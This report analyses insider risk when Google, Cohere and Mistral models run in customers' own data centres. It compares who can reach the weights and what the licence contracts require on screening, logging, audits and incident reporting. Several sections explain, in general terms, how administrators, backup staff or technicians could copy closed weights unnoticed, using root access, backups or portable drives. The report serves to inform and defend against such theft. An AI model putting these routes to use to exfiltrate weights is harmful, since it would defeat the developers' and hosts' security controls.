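# Insider risk when companies host frontier AI models on their own premises without security-cleared staff

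## On-premises frontier models and the people who run them

On-premises hosting means that a company runs an AI model in its own data centre, so that its data stays off the servers of the firm that trained the model. The company running the model is the host, and the firm that trained and licenses it is the developer. Google, the Canadian company Cohere and the French company Mistral AI all sell models this way, and Google's offer includes Gemini, its main family of frontier models (the most capable systems of their time). The buyers are mostly organisations that avoid the public cloud because of legal restrictions or caution. *Private AI Just Got a Lot More Powerful* (LaPan, 2026), an announcement for the computing company Cirrascale, lists public agencies, defence contractors and healthcare organisations among them.

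In its own cloud, a developer hires the people who run the machines and can monitor what they do. When a model runs on a host's premises, that work may fall to host administrators, meaning anyone with technical or physical control of the host's machines. Some are the host's employees, and others are outsourced contractors, who work for another firm that the host pays to run or maintain its systems. Very few of them hold a security clearance, and the developer may never learn their names. Insider risk is the chance that one of these people misuses their access or lets somebody else use it. How much a developer could lose depends on which of them can reach the model itself, and this differs considerably among the three developers.

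### What an insider could take

A language model consists mainly of its weights, a long list of numbers that the developer's computers adjust during training until the model predicts text well. To produce an answer, a relatively short program turns the user's text into numbers and combines them with the weights, layer by layer. Such programs are widely available, and many are free. The weights are the expensive part of the model, because producing them takes months of work and large amounts of computing power. Anyone who has a copy of them and suitable hardware can run the model.

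The weights file is small relative to the cost of making it. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 200 gigabytes. Google has not published the size of its Gemini models, but the server it certifies for one on-premises version has data drives of 15.36 terabytes each, according to Google Cloud. One of those drives could hold more than seventy 200-gigabyte files. Operators often store weights at lower precision to save memory, which makes the file even smaller.

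Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the host may not notice the theft. A developer can cancel a stolen password or close an account that abuses its online service, but it cannot disable a stolen copy of the weights, which runs on someone else's machine without contacting the developer. Whoever has the copy can remove the filters around the model, train it further so that it stops refusing requests, and pass on copies as good as the original. A court can order a known holder to delete the file, but nobody can prove that every copy is gone. The financial loss shrinks over time as newer models make the stolen one less valuable, but the potential for misuse does not shrink in the same way because the stolen model can still do whatever it could do on the day of the theft.

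Many hosts keep their systems air-gapped, with no connection to outside networks. This removes the route that most intruders take. An attacker in another country cannot log in, and malicious code inside has no connection over which to send out hundreds of gigabytes. Staff, however, already work inside the gap, with passes to the building, accounts on the machines and, often, an accepted reason to carry storage devices. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, which describes the disconnected version of Google's on-premises platform, lists a portable device, such as an external hard drive or thumb drive, among the things a host needs for installation. Somebody uses this device to carry Google's software across the gap. The host then verifies that the software has arrived intact by using a checksum, a short number computed from a file, but this does not control what leaves.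 The software has to be carried in repeatedly, because Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms* require hosts to download and install each new release within 30 days of Google's notice, unless they buy the platform on a Google-operated basis.

With no link to the site, the developer cannot see who logged in or how much data left a disk, and has to rely on the records of whoever runs the system.

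### The people around the server

Data-centre technicians mount machines in racks, connect cables and replace failed parts, including disks. Anyone who removes an unencrypted disk has the data on it. Encryption at rest scrambles stored data under a key that the disk does not carry in usable form, so a removed disk cannot be read on its own. In Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud Edge Service Terms*, the 2023 contract for an earlier Google product on customers' sites, Google states that the contents of a stolen disk cannot be recovered outside the server it came from. A technician can still attach a device to a running machine or restart it from other media, unless the machine's settings prevent this. Many companies rent space in another firm's data centre, and the technicians then work for that firm.

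The manufacturer, or a firm it engages, usually provides hardware maintenance as part of the purchase. Google Cloud's *Installation requirements*, for example, includes a parts list that a host must follow exactly when it buys a Dell server for Gemini. The list includes 36 months of next-business-day on-site service and a 36-month "Keep Your Hard Drive" option. Under this type of option, the customer keeps failed disks instead of returning them to the manufacturer. An engineer whom neither the host nor the developer hired may therefore open the machine, although the disks should stay on site.

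System administrators have the widest reach. They install the operating system, apply updates and hold the "root" account, which on an ordinary server can read every file and inspect the memory of every running program. Encryption at rest does not stop them, because the machine has to unlock its disks to work. They often also control the management controller, a small separate computer inside the server that lets them restart the machine, watch its screen or load another operating system remotely. *Trust & Threat Model*, from NVIDIA, whose processors run many of these models, similarly describes a platform operator who controls the bare machine, its firmware, storage, networking and monitoring, and responds to incidents. Where many servers work together, cluster administrators have comparable powers through the software that starts programs on each machine and gives those programs access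 to storage.

Storage and backup administrators may never log in to the server that runs the model, but they manage the disk systems that store its files and the backups the company would use to recover from a failure. If those backups include the model, each one contains a complete copy of the weights, possibly on an older system or in another building, where a different and perhaps larger group of people can open it. Companies that restrict access to the running model sometimes overlook who can open the backups.

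Network and security staff cannot normally read the weights through their own tools, but they control the firewall rules, limits on external drives, alarms and logs that would stop or reveal a theft. An administrator who can both copy a file and erase the record of it is more dangerous than one who can do only one of these, and in a small IT department one person may well have both powers.

Application staff, who build tools on top of the model, mostly send it requests and receive answers. They see the prompts, documents and results, which can be sensitive, but the interface does not give them the weights. They could train an imitation on a large number of the model's answers, but this would take longer than copying the weights and produce an inferior model. Machine-learning engineers are the exception in this group because they install models and set up their storage, and depending on the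 system they may be able to open the weight files.

Firms commonly outsource much of this work. A managed-service provider may run the servers, network and backups for dozens of clients, with staff in another country and a night shift that the client has never met. Companies are more likely to directly employ the people who know the business, including application teams, though many hire consultancies here too. As a result, contractors may hold the accounts that open the model's files, while employees work with its answers.

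### Clearance and employment screening

A security clearance is a government's decision, after investigation, that a person may see classified information. In the United States, a government body or approved contractor with classified work to be done first sponsors the candidate. The candidate fills in a long form on past addresses, jobs, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and criminal record. Investigators check the answers against official records and, for higher levels, interview people who know the candidate. Government adjudicators then decide under thirteen published guidelines, which cover matters such as foreign influence, financial trouble and the mishandling of protected information. The government used to reinvestigate people with Top Secret clearances about every five years and those with Secret clearances about every ten. It has been replacing those reviews with continuous vetting,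 which runs automated checks of criminal, financial and other records for as long as the person holds the clearance.

Employers carry out employment screening themselves or buy it from a commercial agency. It typically covers identity, the right to work, previous jobs, qualifications and criminal record, with a credit check for some posts. The employer decides what counts against a candidate. Most employers screen once, before the first day of work, and many never repeat the checks, so they don't learn of a later debt or conviction unless somebody reports it. Screening seldom covers foreign contacts, which are a substantial part of a clearance investigation. An outsourced contractor's own firm does the screening, and the host may receive only an assurance that the checks took place.

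A private host cannot close this gap by paying more, because staff can apply for a clearance only if their employer has classified work to sponsor them for. A manufacturer that wants an AI model for quality control has no such work, so its storage administrators cannot apply. Corporate hosts will therefore normally have uncleared staff, even when they take security seriously, and a developer that insisted on clearances would in practice sell only to governments and their contractors.

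### Cohere and Mistral: the host as operator

Cohere leaves the running of the machines to the host. Its *Private Deployment Overview* describes two options, deployment on the host's own hardware and deployment on infrastructure the host rents from a cloud provider. On premises, the host buys the servers and graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic), makes sure the drivers match, and manages the installation with guidance from Cohere. The host can also cut the model off from every network.

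According to Cohere's setup guide, *Private Deployment*, a new customer receives a licence key and a list of containers, which are packages that hold a program together with what it needs to run. The host's staff use the key to download the containers and then start them. The platform includes storage for the models, software that answers requests, and a framework for fine-tuning (further training on the host's own data). Cohere can presumably cancel a leaked key, but it can't revoke a container that somebody has already downloaded and copied to another disk.

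Cohere does not state in either guide whether the containers encrypt the weights. Encryption would slow an insider down, and it might stop a technician with a stolen disk or a backup administrator with an old tape. It would do much less against a system administrator, because the program must decrypt the weights into memory to use them, and on an ordinary server the root account can read that memory. Only confidential computing, which uses hardware to block the administrator from reading the memory, would prevent this. Without such hardware, it is safest to assume that a determined host administrator can obtain the weights of a Cohere model.

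Mistral AI's *Partner-served deployment terms* (2026), in force since 28 May 2026, govern models that customers obtain through cloud providers or resellers. The models may run in the provider's cloud or on the customer's own infrastructure. Mistral uses the term "Specific Access" for any product that gives the customer access to the weights, and states that it has no access to the infrastructure involved. A host with Specific Access therefore holds the weights on machines that Mistral cannot access, controlled by whichever employees and contractors run them. Mistral asks such a host to keep the weights confidential, and reserves some rights to audit customers who buy through a reseller.

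Confidentiality only makes sense for weights that are still secret, and Mistral and Cohere have both published some of theirs. A model is open-weight if its developer has put the weights up for download, and closed-weight otherwise. One company can release both kinds. Mistral kept the weights of Mistral Medium 3 closed when it released that model in May 2025, but in December it published those of the larger Mistral Large 3 under a licence that permits almost any use. For later releases, including Mistral Medium 3.5 and Mistral Large 4, a host should check the licence of each release rather than rely on the family name. Cohere published the weights of Command A, from its Command line of business models, in March 2025 for non-commercial use only. A company that wants Command A for its business still needs an agreement with Cohere for permission and support, even though the weights are public.

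Anyone can download the standard weights of Command A, so the developer is no worse off if an insider copies them from a bank's server. The insider can still take the documents that users feed to the model, the answers it gives them, and any version that the host has fine-tuned, all of which belong largely to the host. A fine-tuned version can be the most sensitive of these because it may reproduce parts of the host's data when prompted. These risks give the host good reason to screen its administrators, while the developer's interest in who they are depends on whether the weights were closed.

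### Gemini: Google as operator

Google Distributed Cloud is a package of hardware and software that puts parts of Google's cloud into customers' buildings. Gemini became generally available on it in August 2025, and the platform supports Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, whose weights are closed, as well as Gemma, a separate family whose weights Google publishes (SiliconANGLE, 2025). SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* lists three Singaporean public agencies, the Japanese telecommunications company KDDI and a firm called Liquid C2 as the first users of Gemini on the platform.

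Google sells the platform in two forms. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes an air-gapped form, which is fully disconnected and runs on hardware that Google supplies, and a connected form, which runs on the customer's own hardware with software that Google manages. The two forms distribute administrator rights differently.

For the air-gapped form, Google Cloud's *Documentation audiences for Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* describes three groups of people. The infrastructure operator group sets up the hardware, deploys the system, installs updates and patches, watches security alerts and responds to incidents for the whole installation. The platform administrator group takes over after deployment. It manages user accounts, access rules, quotas and networks for the organisation that uses the system, and it commonly includes IT, database and network administrators,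 security engineers, billing staff and compliance auditors. The application operator group builds and runs the services on top, and includes developers, data scientists and machine-learning engineers. Google says that organisations divide these tasks differently and that several roles may share one task.

Of the three groups, infrastructure operators have the closest access to the weights, because they control the machines and storage that everything else runs on. Platform administrators work within limits set by the infrastructure, although Google lists backup and recovery among the tasks of the IT administrators in this group. Application operators normally access a model through its interface. The descriptions do not specify who employs any of these people, so an infrastructure operator might work for Google, the host or a third firm.

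Under section 10 of its AI services terms, as they stood in August 2026, Google Cloud offers generative foundation models (large general-purpose models, including Gemini) only as part of a "Google-Operated Solution". The host receives a service and no licence to the models. It may access them only through Google's programming interface and may not download any part of them. Google's published terms therefore do not provide for a company's IT department to have root access to an air-gapped Gemini server.

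Section 10 applies notwithstanding anything to the contrary, so for Gemini it prevails over any broader permission elsewhere in the contract. Other clauses could suggest such a permission. They require the host to restrict access to Google's software and models to "Designated Persons", a limited group of employees or agents who need it to deploy or maintain the services, and to delete Google's models when the contract ends. These clauses cover every model that Google trained and has not released openly, not only generative ones. The duties to guard the rooms and storage media are still useful, because a machine that Google operates may be in a building where the host's own people work.

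Google does not define "Google-Operated Solution" in these terms. Capitalised expressions that the terms leave undefined take their meaning from the main agreement between Google and the host, which may vary between hosts. Read plainly, the phrase means that Google is the operator. Google also sets different rules for a "Customer-Operated Solution", which supports the reading that a host cannot run the infrastructure itself and still receive Gemini.

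It is harder to establish whether another firm may operate the platform on Google's behalf. Partners certainly operate it for some customers. Google Cloud's *Shared responsibility model*, a page on third-party services for the air-gapped platform, distinguishes Google from the customer's "operator", some of whose security duties depend on the contract. Telindus' *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, a page by a Google partner in Luxembourg, describes a disconnected platform run by a trusted local provider. However, that description predates Gemini's arrival on the platform and may well concern a kind of deployment that section 10 now excludes for generative models.

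Google's documents are more open about subcontracting than about partnership. The *Google Cloud Master Agreement*, Google Public Sector's general contract for American public bodies, permits Google to subcontract its obligations as long as it remains liable for them. Google Cloud's support terms, *Google Distributed Cloud air gapped*, require customers to arrange access for Google and for "Google-designated individuals" when a repair calls for it. A corporate host may sign a main agreement with different wording, but Google's published air-gapped terms do not restrict the operation of Gemini to Google employees. A host or an outside observer can conclude only that Google is responsible for the operator, and that some of the people with the deepest access may work for another firm.

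### The connected version

In the connected form, the host owns more of the equipment but has less control over the software. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*, the host is responsible for buying, deploying and maintaining a Google-certified server, while Google supplies, deploys and manages everything that runs on it. A complete deployment consists of one certified machine, a Dell server with eight NVIDIA H200 processors.

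The host's staff begin the handover by installing a temporary copy of Linux and running Google's checking program as root, as Google Cloud instructs, using the password of the machine's management controller. They send the report to Google. A Google technician then visits, and Google's own software replaces the temporary system. So the host's staff have root access at a stage when the server holds no Gemini model. Afterwards the host keeps the building, the power, the network and the maintenance contract with Dell, and its administrators manage the model's endpoints, the addresses where applications send requests.

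The model runs inside confidential virtual machines, which keep data and programs encrypted while in use so that server administrators cannot read them. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* says of this type of design, "The host can run the service, but it cannot read the model". The virtual machines need a permanent internet connection, over which Google verifies that nobody has altered the software. According to Google Cloud, they shut down if the connection fails for more than 30 consecutive minutes and stay off until it returns. An air-gapped site has no connection to Google, so it cannot use this check in the same form.

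The model on offer also limits what an insider could gain here. Google's technical description, in a copy from June 2026, lists only Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model from 2025, as available on the connected machine. Sambi had announced in April that the latest Flash models were in preview on newer NVIDIA hardware for connected customers, so the range is widening, but it still consists of Gemini's lighter and faster models.

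Google has used the word "connected" for more than one arrangement, so an older document can mislead a host. In the 2023 contract for what was then called Google Distributed Cloud Edge, Google Cloud owned, installed and repaired the equipment, and gave its own engineers remote access. Google warned that its personnel might include subcontractors. It also forbade customers to let third parties administer the equipment, except contractors that the customer or its affiliates engaged directly. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud*, an overview of the whole range, still describes connected hardware as Google-managed, but for the Gemini product the host must buy and maintain the server.

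The table compares the four on-premises arrangements. "Readable" refers to what host administrators can technically do, except where the entry mentions a contract.

| Product | Hardware owner | Who has administrator rights | Can host administrators read the weights? | Are the weights public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere private deployment, on-premises | Host | Host's employees and contractors | Probably, on ordinary servers; Cohere's guides are silent on encryption | Depends on the model; Command A is public for non-commercial use |
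| Mistral with Specific Access, on the host's infrastructure | Host, or a firm it rents from | Host's employees and contractors; Mistral has no access | Yes | Depends on the model; Mistral Large 3 is public, Mistral Medium 3 is not |
| Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped | Google supplies the hardware; ownership depends on the contract | Google as operator, possibly through subcontractors; the host administers users and applications | The contract forbids downloads and allows access only through the interface | No |
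| Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected | Host | Google for the software; the host for the building, network and hardware maintenance | No, if the confidential virtual machines work as Google describes | No |

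## The view that licence terms and the host's own security are enough

If a host's administrators can read a closed model's weights, as is likely with Cohere and Mistral, the developer depends on its contract and whatever precautions the host takes to protect them. Even Google, which operates Gemini itself, relies on hosts to guard buildings and storage media. None of the three companies asks for background checks on the host's staff in its published contracts.

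A reasonable argument for letting companies host frontier models on their own premises without security-cleared staff is that these companies already know how to protect secrets and have their own reasons to protect the model. If so, a written promise to keep the model safe may be all the developer needs from them.

### The case for present practice

A bank's database administrators can already open every account holder's records, and some of their colleagues look after the cryptographic keys that authorise payments. A manufacturer's storage administrators can open the designs of unannounced products. Criminals and competitors want this material, so over many years the companies have built controls to protect it, such as separate accounts for administrative work, alarms on large data transfers and internal audits. A bank that relies on these controls to protect payment keys can reasonably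 ask why they would not be enough to protect a model it rents.

The host also knows its staff better than a developer could. A supervisor may notice that a technician has become resentful or started working alone at odd hours. A developer such as Cohere or Mistral could at most obtain a certificate that the technician had passed background checks, which might be years old.

The host's interests also overlap with the developer's. Prompts, internal documents and fine-tuned versions of the model often sit on the same systems as the weights, so an administrator who can steal one can often steal the others. Google Cloud gives the host sole use of any version of a Google model that the host fine-tunes, although Google keeps the intellectual property. An insider who copied such a version would take something the host had paid to make. Google may also suspend or terminate the host's use of every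 Google model as soon as the host breaches the security clause.

Buyers' motives also support this view. SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025) describes the use of on-premises Gemini to keep control of sensitive information. A company that chose it for that reason may regard a developer's request for staff records as the kind of intrusion it wanted to avoid. Google Distributed Cloud also comes with tools for controlling insiders. A Google paper on the platform's security design describes continuous authentication of every user and device, and "immutable" audit trails, meaning records that nobody can alter. A Google datasheet lists features including access management, audit logging and monitoring with alerts.

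The defence matters most for closed models that run on machines the host fully controls. These include some of Mistral's models and any that Cohere supplies but has not published.

A host's interests may only partly match the developer's. If a bank loses its customers' records, it may have to notify them, compensate them and answer to a regulator. If an insider copies the model's weights, however, the bank still has a working model and its customers notice nothing. Most of the loss falls on the developer or on people harmed by misuse of the copy. The bank is therefore likely to spend more on protecting customer records than on protecting the weights.

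The weights may also attract people who have no interest in the host's other secrets. Few thieves could do much with a chemical plant's process settings, but anyone with suitable hardware can run a stolen model. An administrator whom nobody would bribe for the plant's own data might be offered a bribe for the weights. A good contract could partly offset this risk by requiring the host to take more care than it would in its own interest.

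### Google's clause on customer security

Google Cloud's "Customer Security Measures" section requires the host to limit access to software and models to a "reasonable number" of Designated Persons, who may be employees or agents. Google sets no maximum, does not ask who these people are, and does not require the host to find out anything about them beyond their need for access.

The word "agents" may not cover all outsourced contractors. An earlier clause on who may use Google's software lists employees, agents and subcontractors separately, but only employees and agents can be Designated Persons. On a strict reading, a technician from a managed-service provider qualifies only as the host's agent, which in law means someone acting on its behalf. Most outsourced administrators arguably do act on the host's behalf, but a host that depends on them should still settle the point in writing, because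 its normal operations might otherwise breach the licence.

The host must also take "reasonable digital security measures" so that only Designated Persons can copy, download, back up, write to or modify the software and models. Google lists access control, access logs, limits on external storage devices, vulnerability scans, firewalls and intrusion detection. The host must also use physical measures to keep everyone else away from the hardware and storage media. Google lists secured rooms, building surveillance, rules for registering and escorting visitors, and a process for tracking custody of the equipment. Both lists are open-ended, so a host may have to do more than they mention.

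These measures protect the models from most people in the building. A visiting engineer has an escort, an application developer cannot open the model's files, and a missing disk leaves a gap in the custody record. The measures do much less to stop a Designated Person, who is allowed to copy and download because installing and backing up the system require it. Logs and limits on storage devices may deter such a person or expose a theft afterwards, but Google does not require anyone other than the Designated Persons to review the logs.

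The duty to report incidents has a similar gap. The host must notify Google "promptly and without undue delay" when it learns that a breach of security has given someone other than a Designated Person access to the software and models. If a Designated Person copies a model to a private drive and keeps it, nobody outside the group has had access yet, and the host could argue that it has nothing to report. The clause also covers unlawful destruction, loss and alteration, but a copy leaves the original intact. Elsewhere Google requires prompt notice of any unauthorised access to its software. That would cover this case if it also mentioned models, which Google mostly treats as separate from software.

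Google also says that the "Reporting Verification" clause in its main agreement with the host applies to the security section. The air-gapped terms do not include that clause, and Google Public Sector's general contract for American public bodies has no clause of that name. The title suggests that Google may verify what the host reports, but the clause may cover little more than usage figures.

The public-sector contract suggests what a main agreement might add. Each party must use reasonable care to protect the other's confidential information. It may share this information with subcontractors only if they need to know it and have confidentiality duties at least as protective as its own. A term like this, which extends a party's duties to its subcontractors, is called a flow-down clause. Google classes its models as confidential information, so a host with a similar main agreement would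 have to bind its contractors to secrecy but would not have to screen them.

Hosts already give Google the details of the administrators or technical employees whom they allow to request technical support. Google Cloud's support terms call them "Designated Contacts", and the host adds them to its account. These contacts need not be the people with access to the models. Google could presumably keep a similar register of Designated Persons, but its published terms do not provide for one.

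### What Google changed between 2024 and 2026

Google wrote these security duties before Gemini arrived on the platform in August 2025. Its terms of 1 February 2024, when the product was called Google Distributed Cloud Hosted, already included the same access limit, digital and physical measures, and incident notice (Google, 2024). Google Cloud repeated them in the version of 10 June 2024. The 2026 text uses the same words, apart from a shorter name for the models and a termination clause moved from another section. The 2024 versions contain special terms for translation services but do not mention Gemini.

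The terms around this section have changed more. In February 2024, the duties covered any model that Google had trained and "not released under an open source license". By June, Google had added "or other", which excludes models it publishes under its own licences. Google released the early versions of Gemma under its own licence, so without the change a host would have had to guard weights that anyone could download.

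Both 2024 versions also gave Google the right to audit the host periodically. This right covered the usage limits and the software section, which included a duty to make "commercially reasonable efforts" to prevent unauthorised access, but not the customer security section. By 2026 the terms no longer included the audit right or any other express right to inspect the host. Google may simply have removed a duplicate, since the 2024 text referred to reporting duties in the main agreement. The 2026 terms also omit a sentence that forbade the host to share Google's models with third parties, although the models remain confidential.

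The main addition, which is in neither 2024 version, is a clause that reserves Gemini for systems Google operates. As its on-premises models became more valuable, Google changed who operates the strongest of them but did not change the conditions for the host's staff. It may have had reasons other than security, such as easier updates and support. Even so, Google had the most detailed security clause of the three developers and did not rely on it to protect Gemini, which counts against the view that such clauses are enough.

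### Mistral's two sets of terms

Mistral publishes separate terms for hosts that buy directly and hosts that buy through partners. *Additional Terms for Use of Mistral AI Products on Customer Infrastructure* (Mistral AI, 2026), in force since 25 March 2026, makes the direct customer solely responsible for configuring its own infrastructure. Mistral offers advice on configuration but states that this is only a recommendation.

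A direct customer must notify Mistral immediately of any suspected or actual unauthorised access to the products or their weights. The notice must give the time, nature and impact of the incident, the product affected, and the measures the host has taken or proposes. The host must also take, and pay for, any steps Mistral reasonably requests to limit the damage. The duty to notify covers suspected access and has no exception for authorised staff who exceed their authority, so it fits an insider case better than Google's clause does.

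Mistral, or an auditor it chooses, may audit a direct customer once a year, on ten business days' notice, during the agreement and for a year afterwards. The customer must give access to its premises and computer systems. The audit covers compliance with the whole agreement, so an auditor could examine how the customer protects the weights.

Mistral AI's terms of 28 May 2026 for sales through cloud providers and resellers are more specific about security. A host with access to the weights must protect them with measures "at least as stringent" as those it uses for its own confidential information of similar sensitivity. A general clause also requires at least the care a reasonable person would take with such information. The host may disclose confidential information only to directors, employees or consultants, only as far as necessary, and only if a written agreement binds them to equally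 strict confidentiality. An outsourced administrator would presumably count as a consultant, though Mistral does not define the word.

Partner customers must also report unauthorised access to the weights immediately. The clause on weights does not mention suspected incidents, but the general confidentiality clause requires prompt notice of any security incident that may lead to disclosure. When the contract ends, the host has seven days to destroy every copy of the products on its infrastructure, including customised versions, and to certify that it has done so.

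Mistral's audit right is weaker in its partner terms than in its direct terms. Mistral must give 30 business days' notice, use an outside auditor, and limit itself to one audit a year. The right applies only when the host bought through a reseller and runs the products on its own infrastructure. A host that obtained the weights through a cloud provider faces no audit under these terms, even if it runs them in its own data centre. The audit covers only the licence and the duties at termination, and the clause on protecting the weights is not part of either. Mistral could argue that the clause falls within the licence, which permits use "only in compliance with these Terms", but a host could reasonably object that this reading would make the limit on the audit's scope pointless.

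Both contracts incorporate Mistral's terms on AI law, which place further duties on hosts of a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risks", the European Union's category for the most capable models. The version in Mistral AI's *Additional Terms* (2025) requires these hosts to cooperate reasonably, on request, with any security or safety measure that reduces those risks. They must also report a serious incident within 48 hours of becoming aware of it, but the terms do not mention screening.

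### Cohere's licence

Cohere's *Client License Agreement*, last updated on 20 July 2026, covers hosts that obtain its models and applications through a resale partner. It makes the host "solely responsible" for the security of the host's environment, whether on its own premises or in a private cloud. The agreement does not list security measures as Google does, or tie the host's care for the weights to the care it takes with its own secrets.

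Under Cohere's licence, contractors count as users, like employees. The host must keep login details secure and give each user separate ones, and it is responsible for any unauthorised use of them. It may not make the products available to third parties. These terms are easy to reconcile when the contractor is a freelancer, but harder when the host has outsourced its whole data centre to another firm. Such a host might want Cohere to confirm that the firm's technicians count as the host's contractors and that the firm itself is not a forbidden third party.

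Cohere's terms class its products as confidential information, which the host must "protect and keep confidential". They do not expressly require the host to tell Cohere about a leak. Cohere's right to audit is broader than Mistral's in some respects. Cohere, its partner or an independent auditor may inspect the host's use of the products on ten days' written notice, during the contract and for a year afterwards, with no limit on the number of audits. The host must remove the products within five days of termination and certify this if Cohere asks.

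Some of Cohere's restrictions indirectly limit whom a host can use as administrators. Nobody may access the products from China, including Hong Kong and Macau, or from Belarus, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Syria. A managed-service provider with a night shift in Hong Kong would therefore need to keep those workers off the system. The host also may not make the products available to anyone on a sanctions or restricted-party list. A cautious host would check its contractors' names against those lists, which is the closest any of the published contracts comes to a personnel check. This comparison would not reveal a criminal record, a false employment history or heavy debts.

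### The contracts compared

The table summarises the current published terms.

| | Google Cloud, air-gapped (2026) | Mistral AI, direct sales (March 2026) | Mistral AI, sales through partners (May 2026) | Cohere, sales through partners (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background screening | No duty | No duty | No duty | No duty, but no access for people on sanctions lists |
| Naming staff to the developer | No duty for people with access to models | No duty | No duty | No duty |
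| Contractors | May be Designated Persons if they are the host's agents | Not mentioned | Consultants allowed under written confidentiality terms | Count as users |
| Logging | Access logs | No access logs; quarterly usage counts for some subscriptions | No duty | No access logs; usage reports |
| Incident notice | Promptly, after access by anyone other than a Designated Person | Immediately, for suspected or actual incidents | Immediately, for unauthorised access or disclosure | No duty |
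| Audit | No right in these terms; "Reporting Verification" in the main agreement | Once a year, ten business days' notice | Once a year, 30 business days' notice, reseller sales only | Ten days' notice, no yearly limit |
| Deletion at the end | Required, no deadline | Not covered in these terms | Within seven days, with a certificate | Within five days, with a certificate on request |

No contract in the table requires a background check. Large customers often negotiate their own terms, and those contracts are not public, so some hosts may have agreed to more. The published terms also refer to documents that may differ between customers, including Google's main agreement, Mistral's order forms and Cohere's terms between partner and client. Cohere separately supplies minimum requirements for the host's environment for North, its platform for workplace AI agents. These requirements are probably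 technical, but they could include conditions for staff.

### A host that does not screen its contractors

Suppose a manufacturer pays a managed-service provider to run its storage, and six of the provider's technicians can open the weight files of a closed model. The provider checked only their identities and right to work, and the manufacturer never asked about them.

Under Google's clause, the manufacturer would have a good defence. Six may well be a reasonable number, and the technicians need access for maintenance. The security measures are meant to keep everyone except Designated Persons away from the models, whereas screening helps to decide who should become a Designated Person. Google could reply that its lists are open-ended, or rely on a duty of reasonable care in the main agreement. However, it would be asking a court to find an unwritten duty to screen in a section detailed enough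 to cover visitor escorts.

Under Mistral's partner terms, whether the manufacturer is in breach would depend partly on how it protects its own secrets. If the same technicians can open its product designs, the weights get the same protection as its own information, which meets the comparative standard. If only screened employees can open the designs, the manufacturer has to protect the weights about as well, and giving unscreened technicians access to them is probably a breach. The comparative standard is therefore stricter for a careful host than for a careless one. A careless host must still meet the minimum of reasonable care, so Mistral would have an argument against it, but a less certain one.

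The duty in Cohere's licence terms to keep the products confidential does not mention reasonable care. Read literally, it makes the manufacturer liable as soon as a technician leaks the weights, however careful the manufacturer has been. This gives the manufacturer a reason to screen technicians but leaves the decision to the manufacturer. Cohere would have little ground to complain about six unscreened technicians until a leak occurred.

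Where a contract does require reasonable care, a court would probably look at what similar organisations do with similar information. A developer could cite published standards. The information-security standard ISO/IEC 27001 includes background checks among its controls, although an organisation can justify leaving a control out. The payment-card industry's security standard requires companies to screen people before giving them access to systems that hold card data. A bank that ignored both standards would struggle to call its conduct reasonable, but a medium-sized manufacturer that has adopted neither could point to many others like it. A duty of reasonable care is therefore strictest for hosts that probably screen their administrators already, and it helps a developer least when the host is careless.

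It also tends to help late. Unless an auditor asks, a developer that receives no information about the host's administrators will usually hear of the six technicians only after something has gone wrong, when the two companies are arguing over who bears the loss. A contract that specified in advance which checks the manufacturer had to make would have served the developer better, and the manufacturer would at least have known what it had agreed to.

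Mistral and Cohere could ask for background checks without renegotiating every contract. Under Mistral's partner terms, each party must take reasonable steps, or steps the other reasonably requests, to prevent leaks by the people it gives confidential information to. Mistral could try to request checks on that basis. It can also make material changes to its direct terms on 30 days' notice. A host that would be materially harmed by a change may object and keep the old terms until its current order expires or for twelve months, whichever is sooner. Cohere reserves the right to amend its licence by posting a new version on its website. As of their most recent published terms, neither company has used these powers to require screening.

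## The view that developers should require screened and named administrators

Developers that license closed models could require hosts to name everyone who can reach the weights and to screen those people first. Google, Mistral and Cohere do not ask for this in their published contracts, but public authorities and several industries already demand it of private firms whose staff have no security clearance. On this view, a developer can get much of what a clearance provides by requiring in the licence a check before access, a repeat check some years later, and a way to refuse people.

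Some of these precedents rest on a statute or regulation, which can give the people doing the checks access to police records and make misuse a crime. Others rest on agreements between companies, which are all a model developer has to rely on.

### Checks backed by law

American police forces and other public agencies often hire private companies to run systems that hold criminal records. The FBI's *Criminal Justice Information Services Security Addendum* (2026) sets terms for these contracts that the agency and the contractor cannot change without the FBI's consent. Each of the contractor's employees receives a copy and signs a certificate, which warns that misuse can lead to dismissal and prosecution. The agency keeps the signatures for audit, and the FBI may suspend access after a violation.

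The fingerprinting requirement comes from the FBI's wider security policy, which the addendum incorporates without mentioning fingerprints itself. According to myctrl.tools' *Personnel Security Screening*, agencies must run fingerprint checks against state and national records before giving anyone unescorted access to unencrypted criminal-justice data or to the secure areas around it. The Georgia Bureau of Investigation's *Personnel Security Requirements* extends this to people who have only physical or logical access to the devices that store the data. That includes host administrators, who may never use the model but control the machine it runs on.

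The results go to the government, and if a check turns up a criminal record, a public official decides whether the person may have access. The contractor has no say. The older version of the FBI's *CJIS Security Policy* recommends but does not require a new check every five years. The FBI modernised the policy's rules on screening and termination in version 6.0 (2024), and version 6.1 took effect on 26 June 2026, according to the California Department of Justice (2026). Auditors will still apply version 5.9.5 until the end of March 2027, according to the Texas Department of Public Safety's *CJIS Policy & Documents*. The addendum is based on a federal regulation on criminal-history records. A Washington State Patrol document quotes that regulation and limits access to employees of the contractor "or its subcontractor" who need the information for their work.

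The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) shares tax data with other public agencies, some of which may pass it to contractors. The draft 2026 revision of the IRS's *Publication 1075*, a security guide for those agencies, lists three minimum checks for everyone with access, including contractors and subcontractors. The agency must send the person's fingerprints to the FBI, check with the local police wherever the person has lived, worked or studied in the past five years, and confirm the person's right to work in the United States. State agencies must repeat the investigation within five years, or enrol the person in a service that keeps the fingerprints on file and checks them again.

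Each state agency decides which results disqualify a person, and must write down its criteria. The IRS does not normally receive the results, but it can ask to see the agency's policy and a sample of completed investigations. These checks are much narrower than a clearance investigation and leave out debts and foreign contacts. The IRS started from a federal standard of almost 30 items and reduced them to three for the states after hearing practical concerns and objections, according to an IRS page on the requirement.

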